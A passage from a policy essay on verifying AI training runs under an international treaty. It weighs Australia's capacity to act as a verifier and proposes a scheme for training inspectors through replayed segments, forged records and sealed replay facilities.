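The article admits that Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to trust Australia equally because of its alliance with the United States. The new institute also has an agreement with Anthropic on joint safety evaluations, which gives it useful experience but would not reassure China. A group of verifiers that included countries closer to China would be more convincing than Australia alone.

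The claim that Australia has no programme that secrets could improve is weaker. Australian developers are working on domestic models, which the article describes as far behind the frontier. Having no frontier laboratory makes a country less likely to compete at the frontier now but more likely to enter later, because foreign methods would add most to models that are behind. With 90 more data centres in development, Australia may one day have enough chips to use those methods.

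Money could also be a problem. Australia's institute has 29.9 million Australian dollars for all its work over four years, or about 7.5 million a year. The three researchers at OpenAI used $400,000 worth of AI in six days.

### A design for a state with no frontier laboratory

A country such as Australia could take part in inspections without seeing the most sensitive information. The following arrangement is the author's inference, and no source proposes it as a whole. Parts of it have precedents in Choi and colleagues' tests on public models and in the substitute bomb that Britain and Norway used in their exercises.

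The country begins with a dozen people who have degrees in computing or electronics. Their instructors train a language model with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of public text. This takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the larger Apertus model needed. At the speed the Apertus team achieved, 64 chips would finish in just over eight hours, so the course could repeat the run many times.

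The instructors publish everything about the run but forge some of the records. The trainees replay segments, learn how much two runs can differ without any forgery, and look for the forged records. They also damage some runs on purpose, by disconnecting a chip or changing a setting, to see what accidental faults look like. Apollo suggests that evaluators practise on a developer's outdated runs, where leaks would matter less. That would be a mistake for this country's inspectors unless the methods were already public, because an old frontier method could still be new to them.

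The trainees then learn to authenticate the tools. They choose devices at random from a batch, take some apart and compare them with the published design. They test the software by feeding it records they know to be false and checking that the red light comes on. After this, they can join international teams that count chips, trace cables and check seals at real data centres.

For a frontier training run, the country receives only conclusions. After the developer has committed to its records, the country's inspector supplies some of the random numbers used to choose which segments to replay, so neither the developer nor the secretariat can steer the choice. The replay takes place in a sealed facility. The inspector can also require the software to change a setting in some of the segments, which should produce a red light. If an altered segment still passes, the tolerance may be too loose.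 The inspector learns the result without seeing the code or the setting.

The secretariat might replay 29 of 1,000 segments and report that 27 passed, two failed, and its analysts accepted the developer's explanation for both failures. A member state can confirm that the choice of segments was random, that the tools matched their design and that nobody broke the seals. It can also calculate how large a falsification a sample of 29 would probably have caught.

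But the country should expect about two failures whether the developer falsified 7% of the run or ran it honestly and 7% of replays drift too far. Replaying more segments would not distinguish these cases, because failures would keep appearing at the same rate in both. Replaying the same two segments on different machines would help, since an honest segment might pass the second time and a forged one should keep failing. However, a segment would also keep failing if a chip had malfunctioned during the original run. Someone would then have to look at the code and data, and under this design that person would work for the secretariat.

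The country could not check that person's reasoning, but it could know how well the analysts had done on its own forgeries, that two analysts from rival states had agreed, and how much of the evidence the secretariat had withheld. Several countries without laboratories could also jointly nominate an analyst they all trusted, under the same long contract and cooling-off period as the others. They would still depend on somebody else's judgement, but they would have chosen the person, and only one more person would see the code, rather than one from each country.

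The country also could not verify that there were no hidden data centres, although its chip inspectors could help look for them. If the treaty banned certain training data, a successful replay would show that the developer had used the data it declared, but not that the data was permitted. To check that, the country would need an AI grader like the one Apollo describes, and would have to trust whoever had written the grader's instructions.

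Afterwards, the country would have a dozen people who could run a small training job and find faults in it. Australia would gain little from this, but a country with few specialists could use these people to start a national AI project. They would have no experience of large runs, though, and their country would still need the chips.
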